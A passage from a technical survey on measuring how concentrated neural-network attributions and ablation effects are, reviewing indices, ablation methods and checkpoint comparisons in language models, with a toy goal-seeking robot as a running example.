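$$G = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\, p_{(i)},$$

where $n$ is the number of units and $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(n)}$ are the shares from smallest to largest. It is 0 when all shares are equal. Entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, and is lower when attribution is more concentrated. Kurtosis compares the fourth power of the units' distances from the average share $\bar{p}$ with the square of their variance:

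$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^4}{\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2\right]^2}.$$

It is high when a few units are extreme outliers. The effective number of components is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ when $n$ units have equal shares and 1 when a single unit has everything.

The table compares a "diffuse" set of five shares (0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10) with a "concentrated" set (0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02). It also includes the extremes for reference.

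| Index | All equal | Diffuse | Concentrated | One unit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top unit | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Share of top two units | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Entropy | 1.61 | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Kurtosis | undefined | 1.70 | 3.21 | 3.25 |
| Effective number | 5 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 1 |

For the diffuse shares, the squares are 0.09, 0.0625, 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.01. They add up to 0.225, and 1/0.225 is about 4.4.

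All the indices rank the two sets the same way by concentration, but they respond differently when units with zero attribution are added. Adding 95 such units raises the Gini coefficients to 0.96 and 0.98 but doesn't change the entropies or effective numbers. Gini coefficients for a few hundred heads are therefore not comparable with those for a few hundred thousand neurons. Kurtosis has a similar problem because its maximum grows roughly in proportion to the number of units.

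The effective number can hide a long tail. Suppose one unit holds half the attribution and 1,000 others share the rest equally. The effective number is 4.0, but the top four units hold only 50.15% of the total. Entropy gives more weight to the tail, and $e^H$, which converts it to a number of units, is about 63. Publishing the whole curve of cumulative shares is safest, because readers can calculate any index from it. The curve still describes only estimated effects, whereas k50 requires ablating the top-ranked units together.

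### When the indices mislead

An error that shifts every score in the same direction can change the apparent concentration. Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that many components' errors had the same sign on a single prompt. If attribution overestimates each of the five concentrated effects by 0.10, the scores become 0.90, 0.20, 0.15, 0.13 and 0.12, and the effective number rises from 1.5 to 2.5. If this error occurred at only one of two checkpoints, it would look like a change in the network.

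Concentration is also hard to measure when some contributions are positive and others negative. Suppose three units contribute +5, −4 and +1 to an agent's preference for its goal, where the negative unit pulls it towards a useless key. The net effect is 2, so the units' shares of it are 250%, −200% and 50%, which make no sense as a measure of concentration. Taking absolute values gives sensible shares of 50%, 40% and 10%, and an effective number of 2.4. But if further training weakens the distraction from −4 to −1, the effective number falls to 1.8, even though the units that favour the goal haven't changed.

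Signed and absolute rankings also select different units. The distracting unit ranks last by signed score but second by absolute score. Hanna and colleagues ranked edges by absolute score because, they note, selecting the highest signed scores would produce a circuit that performs better but leaves out components that matter because they reduce performance.

Averaging signed scores can give even the most important unit a score of zero. In the robot's original room, switching B from "cup" to "book" lowers the preference for stepping left. In a mirrored room, where the cup is on the right, the same switch raises it. The two scores average to zero, although B determines the target in both rooms. Scoring the preference for the requested object instead of the preference for "left" prevents this cancellation.

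A more general solution is to take absolute values before averaging, as Kramár and colleagues did with their estimates. But random errors then no longer cancel, so thousands of irrelevant neurons can each keep a small positive score and make attribution look diffuse. Scores for different token positions can also cancel when they are added together. This made little difference in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), where attributions under different input conditions were about equally similar whether or not the researchers first added up the positions.

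Averaging over inputs can also make many small circuits look like one large one. If each of 100 prompts depends equally on five neurons that no other prompt uses, the effective number is 5 for every prompt but 500 for the average. Real networks can come fairly close to this. Li and Subramani found very little overlap between the neuron circuits for different examples.

They also followed the training of OLMo-2-1B, an open language model. Examples of the same task shared the most units within the first 32 billion tokens, and fewer as training continued. An index calculated from average attributions could therefore make a behaviour appear to spread out even if each example still used as few units as before. To distinguish this from each example using more units, one could calculate the effective number for each input and compare the average with the effective number of the pooled attributions.

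### Neurons can be as sparse as learned features

Until recently, the evidence suggested that circuits of neurons were much larger than circuits of SAE features. In the small model Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 features accounted for most of the model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. This matched earlier work and supported the view that researchers must undo superposition before they can find compact mechanisms.

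In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that the gap came largely from how researchers had measured neurons. They used four types of sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and ranked units using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They kept the top-ranked units, set the others to their average activity, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained on 40 new pairs.

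Measuring neurons before the MLP's final mixing step removed much of the gap. Integrated gradients still gave slightly larger circuits for neurons than for SAE features, but relevance patching, which found the circuit of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, removed the remaining difference. Relevance patching may not have this advantage for larger units. On a benchmark of heads and MLP blocks, its average error was 0.08, the same as that of plain edge attribution patching.

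Small sets of neurons can also represent recognizable steps of reasoning. When the chat version of the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution. They picked out 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions, and the 23 neurons formed groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activity of a single neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

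The finding is useful for checkpoint studies because every checkpoint already has the same set of neurons. SAEs need extra training to fit each checkpoint, and a change in the number of features could come from the new SAE instead of the network. But verb agreement is a simple behaviour with matched inputs, and their shared sentence structure makes averaging unusually safe. It is not yet known whether an agent's pursuit of a goal over many steps is as sparse.

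### The same performance with far fewer connections

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, showed that a model can keep nearly the same performance while its circuits become much smaller. They took trained language models and added a gate to every attention edge, which here means a link that lets one token position read from another within a head. A closed gate blocks the link completely. Further training then minimized the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction error below a limit:

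$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}\big[|A_{\ell}|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CE} \le \tau.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $|A_\ell|$ is the number of open gates in layer $\ell$, CE is the average error in predicting the next token, and $\tau$ is the limit on that error. The procedure increased the pressure to close gates when the error was below $\tau$ and reduced it when the error was above.

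GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention edges, and OLMo-7B used 0.44%. The error limit was 3.50 for GPT-2, whose original error was 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, whose original error was 2.25. Both models finished within 0.01 of their limits. An increase from the original error to the limit lowers the geometric average of the probability assigned to the correct token by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo. OLMo also largely kept its scores on several standard tests.

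Draye and colleagues then counted the components needed to explain 90% of the models' preference for the correct answer on several tasks. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. To continue a repeated string of letters, for example, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9. Attribution was also more concentrated in the sparse GPT-2, which needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions within heads to reach 90% of the attribution for a link between two learned features.

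The fall in heads is more informative than the fall in edges, because the training directly penalized the number of edges but not the number of heads. Both show that a network can use different numbers of components for the same behaviour. A diffuse attribution profile is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour needs many components, and a concentrated one may reflect the training method more than the task.

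Attribution in a goal-directed agent could become more concentrated between two checkpoints because the agent has developed a compact mechanism for pursuing its goal, or because training favours sparse computation of every kind. Researchers can test the second explanation by measuring attribution for behaviours unrelated to the goal at the same checkpoints. If attribution for those behaviours becomes concentrated at the same rate, the trend is not specific to the goal.

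## Measuring how concentrated the effect of ablation is

Attribution scores estimate the effect of changing one unit at a time. To measure ablation concentration, researchers remove units in groups and record how much of the behaviour disappears. If removing 20 neurons out of a million eliminates an agent's goal-seeking, the behaviour depends on those 20, even if their attribution scores were low. But if the network also needs those neurons for everything else it does, the result is weak evidence about goals. Ablation can also miss important units, because a network with backup units can keep a behaviour after losing the units that normally produce it.

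### Drawing the curve

The procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the units on one set of inputs, by attribution or by swapping each unit's activity separately.
2. On a second set of inputs, ablate the top-ranked unit, then the top two, the top four and so on.
3. Plot the share of the behaviour lost against the number of units ablated.
4. Draw the same curve for random groups that contain as many units from each layer as the ranked groups do.

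The second set of inputs is needed because, among a million neurons, some will rank highly on any one set by luck. Matching the random groups by layer, as Hod and colleagues did for clusters, controls for differences in sensitivity between layers.

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) reports curves of this kind for models that solve logic puzzles step by step. At each step, a model must choose a known fact, decide whether it needs another, and choose a rule to apply. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that called for different choices, copied the activity of attention heads from one run into the other, and ranked the heads by the effect. On new prompts, copying the activity of the top 3% of heads for a decision moved the model nearly all the way to the other prompt's choice of fact or rule. For the decision to stop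 adding facts, it moved the model 60% to 85% of the way. Heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt generally had much less effect, even as a group.

A ranking based on a single run may not be reliable. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) studied models stuck repeating themselves and ranked their neurons separately for several outputs from the same prompt. The top 100 neurons for two outputs overlapped by only about 10% on average in one model and 20% in another. Agents vary from run to run in the same way, so researchers should rank units on many episodes and check how much the ranking changes.

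The curve also depends on whether researchers measure one decision or a whole run. *Prune to Probe* (2026) selected coordinates that affected whether a model kept writing, and ablating them changed that decision far more than random ablation did. Applying an edit based on these coordinates throughout each response at first seemed to save 173 tokens per prompt, but in a replication with 512 prompts the average saving was 18 tokens, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For an agent, a large effect on the next action is therefore weak evidence that the same units control the whole episode.

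### What to put in a unit's place

What an ablation removes depends on whether the replacement is zero, an average or a value from another input. To see the difference, write a unit's activity on input $x$ as

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the average over some reference set of inputs and $\delta(x)$ is the part that varies. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation keeps $\mu$ and removes only $\delta(x)$. Swapping keeps $\mu$ and replaces $\delta(x)$ with the variation from the other input.

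Suppose a unit in the cup-or-book robot has an activity of 21 when the instruction is "cup" and 19 when it is "book". Mean ablation sets it to 20 in both runs, which removes the information about the instruction and little else. Zero ablation sets it to 0, a change of about 20, which is ten times the difference between the instructions. Later layers have never received a value like 0 from this unit, so they may malfunction for reasons unrelated to the goal. Swapping sets the unit to 19 in the cup run, which should send the robot to the book if this unit controls the target.

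Li and Subramani used zero ablation for their main results but point out that zero is an arbitrary value, with no reason to expect it to be neutral. An average can be just as unnatural. For example, a unit whose activity is always either 5 or −5 never takes its average value. Swapped values do occur on real inputs, though the combination of old and new activity may still be unusual. But swapping leaves $\mu$ in place, so, like the goal contrast, it misses computation that is the same on both inputs.

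### Necessity, sufficiency, k50 and selectivity

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, define two scores that combine these kinds of ablation. They studied pairs of sentences such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", which need "is" and "are". Let $D_b$ be the average log-odds of the first sentence's correct verb over the second's when the model reads the first sentence, and let $D_s$ be the same log-odds when it reads the second. For a group of units $C$,

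$$\mathrm{Nec}(C) = \frac{D_b - D_{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{D_b}, \qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C) = \frac{D_b - D_{C \leftarrow s}}{D_b - D_s}.$$

$D_{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}$ is the log-odds on the first sentence after mean ablation of the group, and $D_{C \leftarrow s}$ is the log-odds on the first sentence after replacing the group's activity with its activity on the second sentence. Necessity is 1 if ablation removes the model's whole preference. Sufficiency is 1 if swapping the group's activity has the same effect as swapping the sentences.

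In the robot's case, $D_b$ is 2.08 for "cup" and $D_s$ is −1.39 for "book". If swapping unit B alone changes the log-odds from 2.08 to −1.39, B's sufficiency is 100%. With B ablated, the robot steps left with probability 0.60 and right with probability 0.30, so the log-odds are 0.69 and B's necessity is only 67%. Necessity falls short of 100% because the robot has a remaining bias to the left that doesn't depend on the instruction. Using each instruction as the first input equally often, and averaging the log-odds before dividing, cancels this bias and gives a necessity of 100%. Yao and colleagues balanced singular and plural subjects in their sentences, which has the same effect.

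A group can be "sufficient" in this sense even if it can't perform the task alone, because the rest of the network is still running. A stricter test keeps the group and ablates everything else, as Arora and colleagues did for verb agreement. Yao and colleagues avoided this test because "everything else" is hard to define when testing a single component.

Different papers also use the same words for different measurements. Nguyen and colleagues measure necessity by swapping, not by mean ablation, and a lower score means the heads are more necessary. One minus their necessity score is the formula that Yao and colleagues call sufficiency.

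The number k50 combines the two scores. If $C_k$ is the group of the $k$ top-ranked units,

$$k_{50} = \min\{k : \min(\mathrm{Nec}(C_k), \mathrm{Suff}(C_k)) \geq 0.5\}.$$

Yao and colleagues used k50 to follow language models through training. They tested groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 units and so on, and interpolated between them on a logarithmic scale. If 16 neurons have a necessity of 0.42 and a sufficiency of 0.55, and 32 neurons have 0.60 and 0.70, the lower score crosses 0.5 a little less than halfway between the two groups, which gives a k50 of about 22. A better ranking of the units might reach the threshold with fewer of them, so k50 is an upper limit on the smallest number needed.

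None of these scores shows whether the units matter for anything else. For that, researchers need selectivity, which can be as simple as a difference:

$$\mathrm{Sel}(C) = L_{\text{target}}(C) - L_{\text{other}}(C).$$

$L$ is the share of above-chance performance that the network loses when researchers ablate $C$. They measure it on the target behaviour and on other behaviours. Some researchers report the ratio of the two losses instead, which can lead to a different conclusion.

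### When either of two units is enough

Suppose the robot turns towards the cup if either unit X or unit Y is on, and both normally are. Removing either unit alone changes nothing because the other is still on, but removing both stops the behaviour. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this an OR gate and contrast it with an AND gate, where the behaviour needs both units, and an adder, where the units' contributions add up.

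| How X and Y combine | Lost without X | Lost without Y | Lost without both | Regained by restoring only X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Both are necessary (AND) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| They add up equally | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

An ablation curve can be misleading when units form an OR gate, meaning that either X or Y alone is enough to produce the behaviour. If the robot has 100 units and only X and Y matter, ablating units one at a time gives all 100 a score of zero. The ranking is then arbitrary, and a researcher who works down it will remove 67 units on average before both X and Y are gone. The curve makes the behaviour look diffuse, although it depends on only two units.

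The last column of the table suggests that researchers can find OR gates by starting with both units off and restoring each one separately, since either unit brings back the whole behaviour. Restoring one unit at a time misses AND gates, because they need both units on. Chen and colleagues therefore use both removal and restoration. They classify a connection as part of an OR gate if only restoration finds it, and as part of an AND gate if only removal does. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates joined paths for different functions that were all necessary. They also conclude that attribution patching misses OR gates completely when it starts from the intact run.

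Backups are common enough in trained networks to matter. Shilov and colleagues' six neurons for words after "an" were one example. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup attention heads in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one separately identified the backups poorly, with scores between 0.60 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A ranking that took account of other ablations scored between 0.94 and 0.97. This held whether the replacement was zero, an average, a value from another input or random noise, so the choice of replacement does not explain the poor scores from separate ablation.

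Nguyen and colleagues also found signs of backups when they removed the heads for several decisions at once. For each of the three decisions in their logic puzzles, they zeroed the most important heads, about 1% of the total. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, removing the heads for one decision harmed Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 little more than removing random heads, but removing the heads for all three did considerably more harm. They suggest that heads that read the prompt for one decision can replace those for another unless the ablation removes them all.

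This is plausible, but the joint ablation also removed about three times as many heads. A joint loss larger than the sum of the separate losses would be evidence of backups. Even then, accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2.5 in log-odds and each of three groups contributes 1. Removing one or two groups leaves the answer correct, and removing all three makes it wrong, so the groups look like backups for one another even though their effects add up. Measuring the log-odds avoids this mistake.

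### Separate neurons for separate kinds of reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran the largest ablation study of this kind, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They asked whether language models, like the human brain, use different networks for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They collected 46 tasks from these four domains and tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

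Each task consisted of pairs of prompts with a small difference that changed the answer, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". For each task, the researchers used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of MLP neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They then ablated one task's neurons while the model performed a second task, replacing the neurons' activations with those from the other prompt in the second task's pair.

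The selected neurons overlapped by 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, where overlap is the number of neurons the two tasks share divided by the number selected for either. Two tasks in the same domain therefore shared about 23% of each one's neurons, compared with about 6% for tasks in different domains. Ablating a task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The table gives the results by domain.

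| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within / across domains | Accuracy lost in same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% / 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 44.3 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% / 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 10.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% / 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% / 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Formal reasoning dominates the average because its 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average loss from 25.9 to 19.1 points. The ablation result for social reasoning was not statistically significant. But the overall pattern appeared in all six models, and neurons that matter for another task are a harder control than random neurons, most of which do nothing important.

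The size of the losses depends heavily on the ablation method. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating neurons for one formal task lowered performance on other formal tasks by 32.9 points with swapped activity, 8.0 with averages and 6.2 with zeros. Han and colleagues explain that swapped activity gives the model wrong information, whereas the other methods only remove information. With all three methods, the loss was larger in the same domain than in others.

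The number of ablated neurons also affects measured selectivity, and the direction of the effect depends on whether selectivity is calculated as a ratio or a difference. When the researchers increased the number of neurons from 0.05% to 5% of the total in the same model, the loss in the same domain rose from 15.0 to 43.0 points and the loss in other domains rose from 1.2 to 16.6. The larger groups look less selective by the ratio of these losses, which fell from 12.9 to 2.6, but more selective by the difference, which rose from 13.8 to 26.4 points. Checkpoint studies should therefore fix the formula, units and thresholds in advance.

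Tasks in the same domain use similar words, which might explain why they share neurons. To test this, Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four clusters by neuron overlap and compared the clusters with the four domains. The match scored 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Clustering by prompt similarity scored at most 0.39, so wording probably explains some of the pattern but not all.

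The researchers also repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). The model answered both versions correctly on 77% of pairs in the language tasks but on only 3% to 9% in the three kinds of reasoning, where guessing would give 25%. On the reasoning pairs, it usually preferred the same answer for both versions. The ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap was 2.7, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 in the large models, and it fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. Han and colleagues conclude that the modular pattern depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks and does not come from the prompts alone.

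The control supports that conclusion, but GPT-2 is also almost 200 times smaller than the smallest of the other models and was not trained to follow instructions. An early checkpoint of one of the large models, saved before it could solve the tasks, would be a closer comparison.

None of the 46 tasks requires a model to pursue a goal over many steps. If a goal component exists, it might also serve every domain, and a search for neurons specific to one domain would miss it. It would then be among the neurons that different domains share. The 3.0% overlap is small, but it is about 60 times what two random sets of this size would have. The shared neurons could include a goal component, or they could be parts that the model needs for any task.

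### Neurons that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report an even more concentrated effect, in units that seem closer to an agent's goal. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the reward the agent can expect from there on. Xu and colleagues trained a small probe to predict, from a language model's hidden state at one layer, how likely the model was to answer a problem correctly. They ranked the coordinates of the hidden state by the size of the probe's weights on them, and called the top-ranked ones "value neurons". (These are coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons in an MLP.)

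They then took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning and set the top 1% of coordinates to zero in one layer at a time. The table shows the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. For the last column, they selected coordinates by the same method, but with a probe that predicted the next token instead of success.

| Layer | Intact | Value neurons zeroed | Random coordinates zeroed | Next-token coordinates zeroed |
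|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.2% | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 75.2% | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 75.2% | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 75.2% | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% |
| Average | 75.2% | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% |

To test whether the loss was specific to reasoning, Xu and colleagues zeroed the value neurons in layer 2 and gave the model two tests of factual recall. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other. On three reasoning tests, accuracy fell by 16.0 to 40.2 points.

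The factual tests are encouraging, but they don't rule out more general damage. Solving a mathematics problem usually takes much more text than naming a fact. If zeroing the coordinates had a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer at each token, a ten-token factual answer would remain intact 99% of the time and a 700-token solution about 50%. Accuracy on the mathematics problems would then fall from 75.2% to about 37%, as it did for layer 2, even though the damage per token was the same for both kinds of question. A long task that needs little reasoning would be a better control. The factual tests also covered only layer 2, so they don't show whether the model could still recall facts after the much greater damage in layer 5.

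Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sets of model outputs might select different coordinates. The selected coordinates might also overlap with ones that have unusually large activations, and zeroing a very large activation is a drastic change whatever the coordinate represents. To partly address the second problem, they zeroed layer 2 coordinates chosen for extreme activations or related properties. This lowered the MATH500 score by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for zeroing the value neurons. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication that improved their understanding of the results, but they do not report its findings.

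Even if the effect is specific to reasoning, a value estimate is different from a goal. A model could use an estimate of its chances of success to decide whether to check its work, while other parts of the model determine what it is trying to achieve. Changing the estimate would then change how often the model checks its work without changing its goal.

### Parts that the whole network needs

Some small groups of neurons are necessary for almost everything a model does. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that were highly active on four prompts covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a multilingual task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they found 90 such "keystone neurons" among 1.2 million, counting every row or column of the weight matrices as a neuron. Setting these 90 to zero reduced the model's accuracy to zero on tests of all four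 abilities, while removing 90 random neurons hardly changed it.

An ablation curve for goal-seeking would fall steeply once neurons like these were ablated. Their necessity would be high, far above that of random groups, even though they have no special connection with the goal. Setting the neurons to their average activity instead of zero would not reveal the mistake either. When Ji and colleagues did this to the keystone neurons, accuracy was still zero on all four tests.

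The usual check for general damage is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, but it can also fail to detect the damage. Removing the keystone neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised its perplexity on web text from 12 to 522. In Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, although accuracy was again zero on all four tests. A study of goal-directed computation should therefore include other tasks that are as long and difficult as the target task.

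The goal contrast helps only if the agent remains competent. A robot that has lost all its abilities chooses its steps without regard to the instruction, so its contrast score falls to zero, as it does when unit B is missing. But without B, the robot still walked to one of the objects 90% of the time. Researchers should report this rate alongside the contrast score.

Swapping gives better evidence because damage alone is very unlikely to make the robot competently pursue a different goal. If copying a group's activity from the book run into the cup run makes the robot fetch the book, by a sensible route and about as reliably as usual, the group carries information about which goal to pursue. The group may only be relaying the instruction, so the earlier tests for distinguishing a target from a word or a movement are still needed.

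Another control compares two outcomes within the same run. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used it on a model that solves Sudoku puzzles. On boards where two cells each had only one possible digit, the model divided its probability roughly equally between the two moves. Ablating the neurons for one move lowered that move's probability by 0.59 and barely affected the model's score for the other, whereas general damage would have affected both. Researchers could run the same test on an agent with two errands, such as fetching a cup and posting a letter. If ablating a group of neurons stops the agent from fetching the cup but not from posting the letter, the group is specific to one goal. If the agent abandons both errands but can still walk, see and answer questions, the group may be part of a general mechanism for pursuing goals.

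## Comparing checkpoints fairly

Suppose that k50, the number of top-ranked units that account for half of a behaviour, is 500 at one checkpoint and 30 at a later one. The behaviour may have become more concentrated, but k50 could also have fallen because the early checkpoint could barely perform the behaviour, the researchers used different inputs, or something unusual happened in that training run. Two 2026 studies followed small Pythia language models through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Between them, the studies encountered most of these problems and solved some.

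### Matching checkpoints on performance

Necessity and sufficiency are measured as fractions of a model's preference for the correct answer, so they are unreliable when that preference is weak. A measurement error of 0.05 in log-odds is about 1.5% of a preference of 3.4, but 50% of a preference of 0.1. Yao and colleagues left early checkpoints out of their ranking of attention heads for this reason. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, likewise warn that circuits from early checkpoints with poor performance generally mean little.

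The safest comparison is between checkpoints that perform equally well. Yao and colleagues could make this comparison because their models learned to match verbs to subjects early, and their performance on this task then changed little. They studied a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and ten versions of one with 410 million, each trained from a different random seed. They counted a pair of sentences as correct only if the model preferred the right verb in both. At step 512, every model got less than 2% of pairs right. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9%, and it was 91.7% at the end. Over the same period, the median lead of the correct verb over the wrong one rose only from 3.35 to 3.39. The larger model's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, and its lead rose from 3.21 to 3.48.

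At each checkpoint, they ranked the MLP neurons from scratch on 400 sentence pairs and calculated k50 on 192 other pairs. The table gives the results for neurons at the subject of the sentence ("key" in "The key to the cabinet").

| Model | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, seed 0 | 766 | 152 | 55 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| 410M, seed 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
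| 410M, seed 2 | 345 | 153 | 39 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| 410M, seed 3 | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| 410M, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |
| 410M, seed 5 | 477 | 319 | 311 | 178 | 58 | 29 |
| 410M, seed 6 | 569 | 198 | 109 | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| 410M, seed 7 | 473 | 90 | 29 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| 410M, seed 8 | 467 | 114 | 42 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| 410M, seed 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| 1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |

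In all eleven models, k50 fell steeply between steps 2,000 and 18,000, after the models had learned the task. This is good evidence that a behaviour can come to depend on fewer neurons without improving.

In the 1B model, however, k50 halved from 42 to 21 between steps 8,000 and 18,000, then rose to 41 by step 50,000. Comparing only steps 18,000 and 143,000 would suggest that the circuit grew from 21 neurons to 31. These late changes are also close to the limit of the method's resolution, because any k50 between 16 and 32, or between 32 and 64, is interpolated.

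A smaller count at the subject doesn't necessarily mean a smaller circuit overall, because the computation can move to other words. In the 1B model, between step 2,000 and the end of training, the highest attribution score of any neuron rose about eightfold at the subject, 66-fold at the last word before the verb, and 157-fold at the preposition. When the threshold was 70% instead of 50%, the 1B model's count rose again at the last checkpoint, probably because neurons after the subject had become more important. But the shift to later words can't explain the whole trend, because when Yao and colleagues ranked neurons from several positions together, the top 16's share of the necessity that 1,024 neurons added rose from 12% at step 2,000 to 52% at the end.

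### Using the same inputs

This study ran every checkpoint on the same sentences, but researchers often analyse only the prompts a model answers correctly, and that set grows during training. Suppose an early checkpoint solves 100 easy problems that each need 10 neurons, and a later one also solves 100 hard problems that each need 50. The average rises from 10 to 30 even if the model solves the easy problems exactly as before. Researchers can avoid this by using only the problems that both checkpoints solve. With agents, a better one also visits different states, so researchers need to run every checkpoint on the same recorded situations.

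Separate test sentences are most useful if they differ from the ranking sentences in more than a few words. For the final 1B checkpoint, Yao and colleagues assembled a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, partly by hand. Swapping its activity between singular and plural sentences had 83% of the effect of swapping the sentences themselves. The figure was 82% with new subjects and 85% with new verbs, but only 42% when an adverb such as "often" came just before the verb. The circuit is evidently more general than a list of memorized nouns, but the model seems to rely on other units when the sentence structure is different. A count based on one sentence type would miss changes in those units.

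### Using several training runs

Nine of the ten 410M runs came from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which retrained five sizes of Pythia with nine new seeds each. The seed determined the initial weights and the order and packing of the training text. Runs of the same size usually reached similar accuracy, but the models agreed only moderately on individual answers, so two models with matching scores may still behave differently.

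With ten runs, we can check which parts of the k50 trend recur. If rises and falls were equally likely, k50 would fall in all ten runs only about once in 1,000 times. It did fall in all ten between steps 2,000 and 18,000, which is strong evidence of a real decline. Between steps 50,000 and 143,000, it fell in six runs and rose in four, which is no evidence of a trend.

Sudden spikes in training error are the obvious cause of two of the four rises in k50. The spikes occurred in seeds 3 and 4, which van der Wal and colleagues had already identified as outliers because their final accuracy was unusually low. Yao and colleagues found that k50 jumped at the same points, around step 83,000 for seed 3 and step 123,000 for seed 4. Seed 3 kept its ability to match verbs to subjects, and its k50 fell back to 30 by the end of training. Seed 4 lost much of the ability and relearned it, but its k50 was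 still 255 when training stopped. A researcher who had only seed 4 might have concluded that subject-verb agreement becomes more diffuse late in training.

Seeds 2 and 9 are harder to dismiss because neither run was an outlier. After reaching their lowest points, their k50 values roughly doubled, from 23 to 48 for seed 2 and from 24 to 58 for seed 9. Yao and colleagues describe a general pressure towards sparser circuits. I think the evidence supports this for the early part of training but not for the last two-thirds.

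Random controls need repeating as well. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that ablating one random group of heads in Pythia 1B raised its score on a test involving repeated text from 4% to 36%. Scores for eight more random groups averaged 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28%. If researchers drew one random group at each checkpoint, this variation could produce or hide a trend.

### When concentration accompanies better performance

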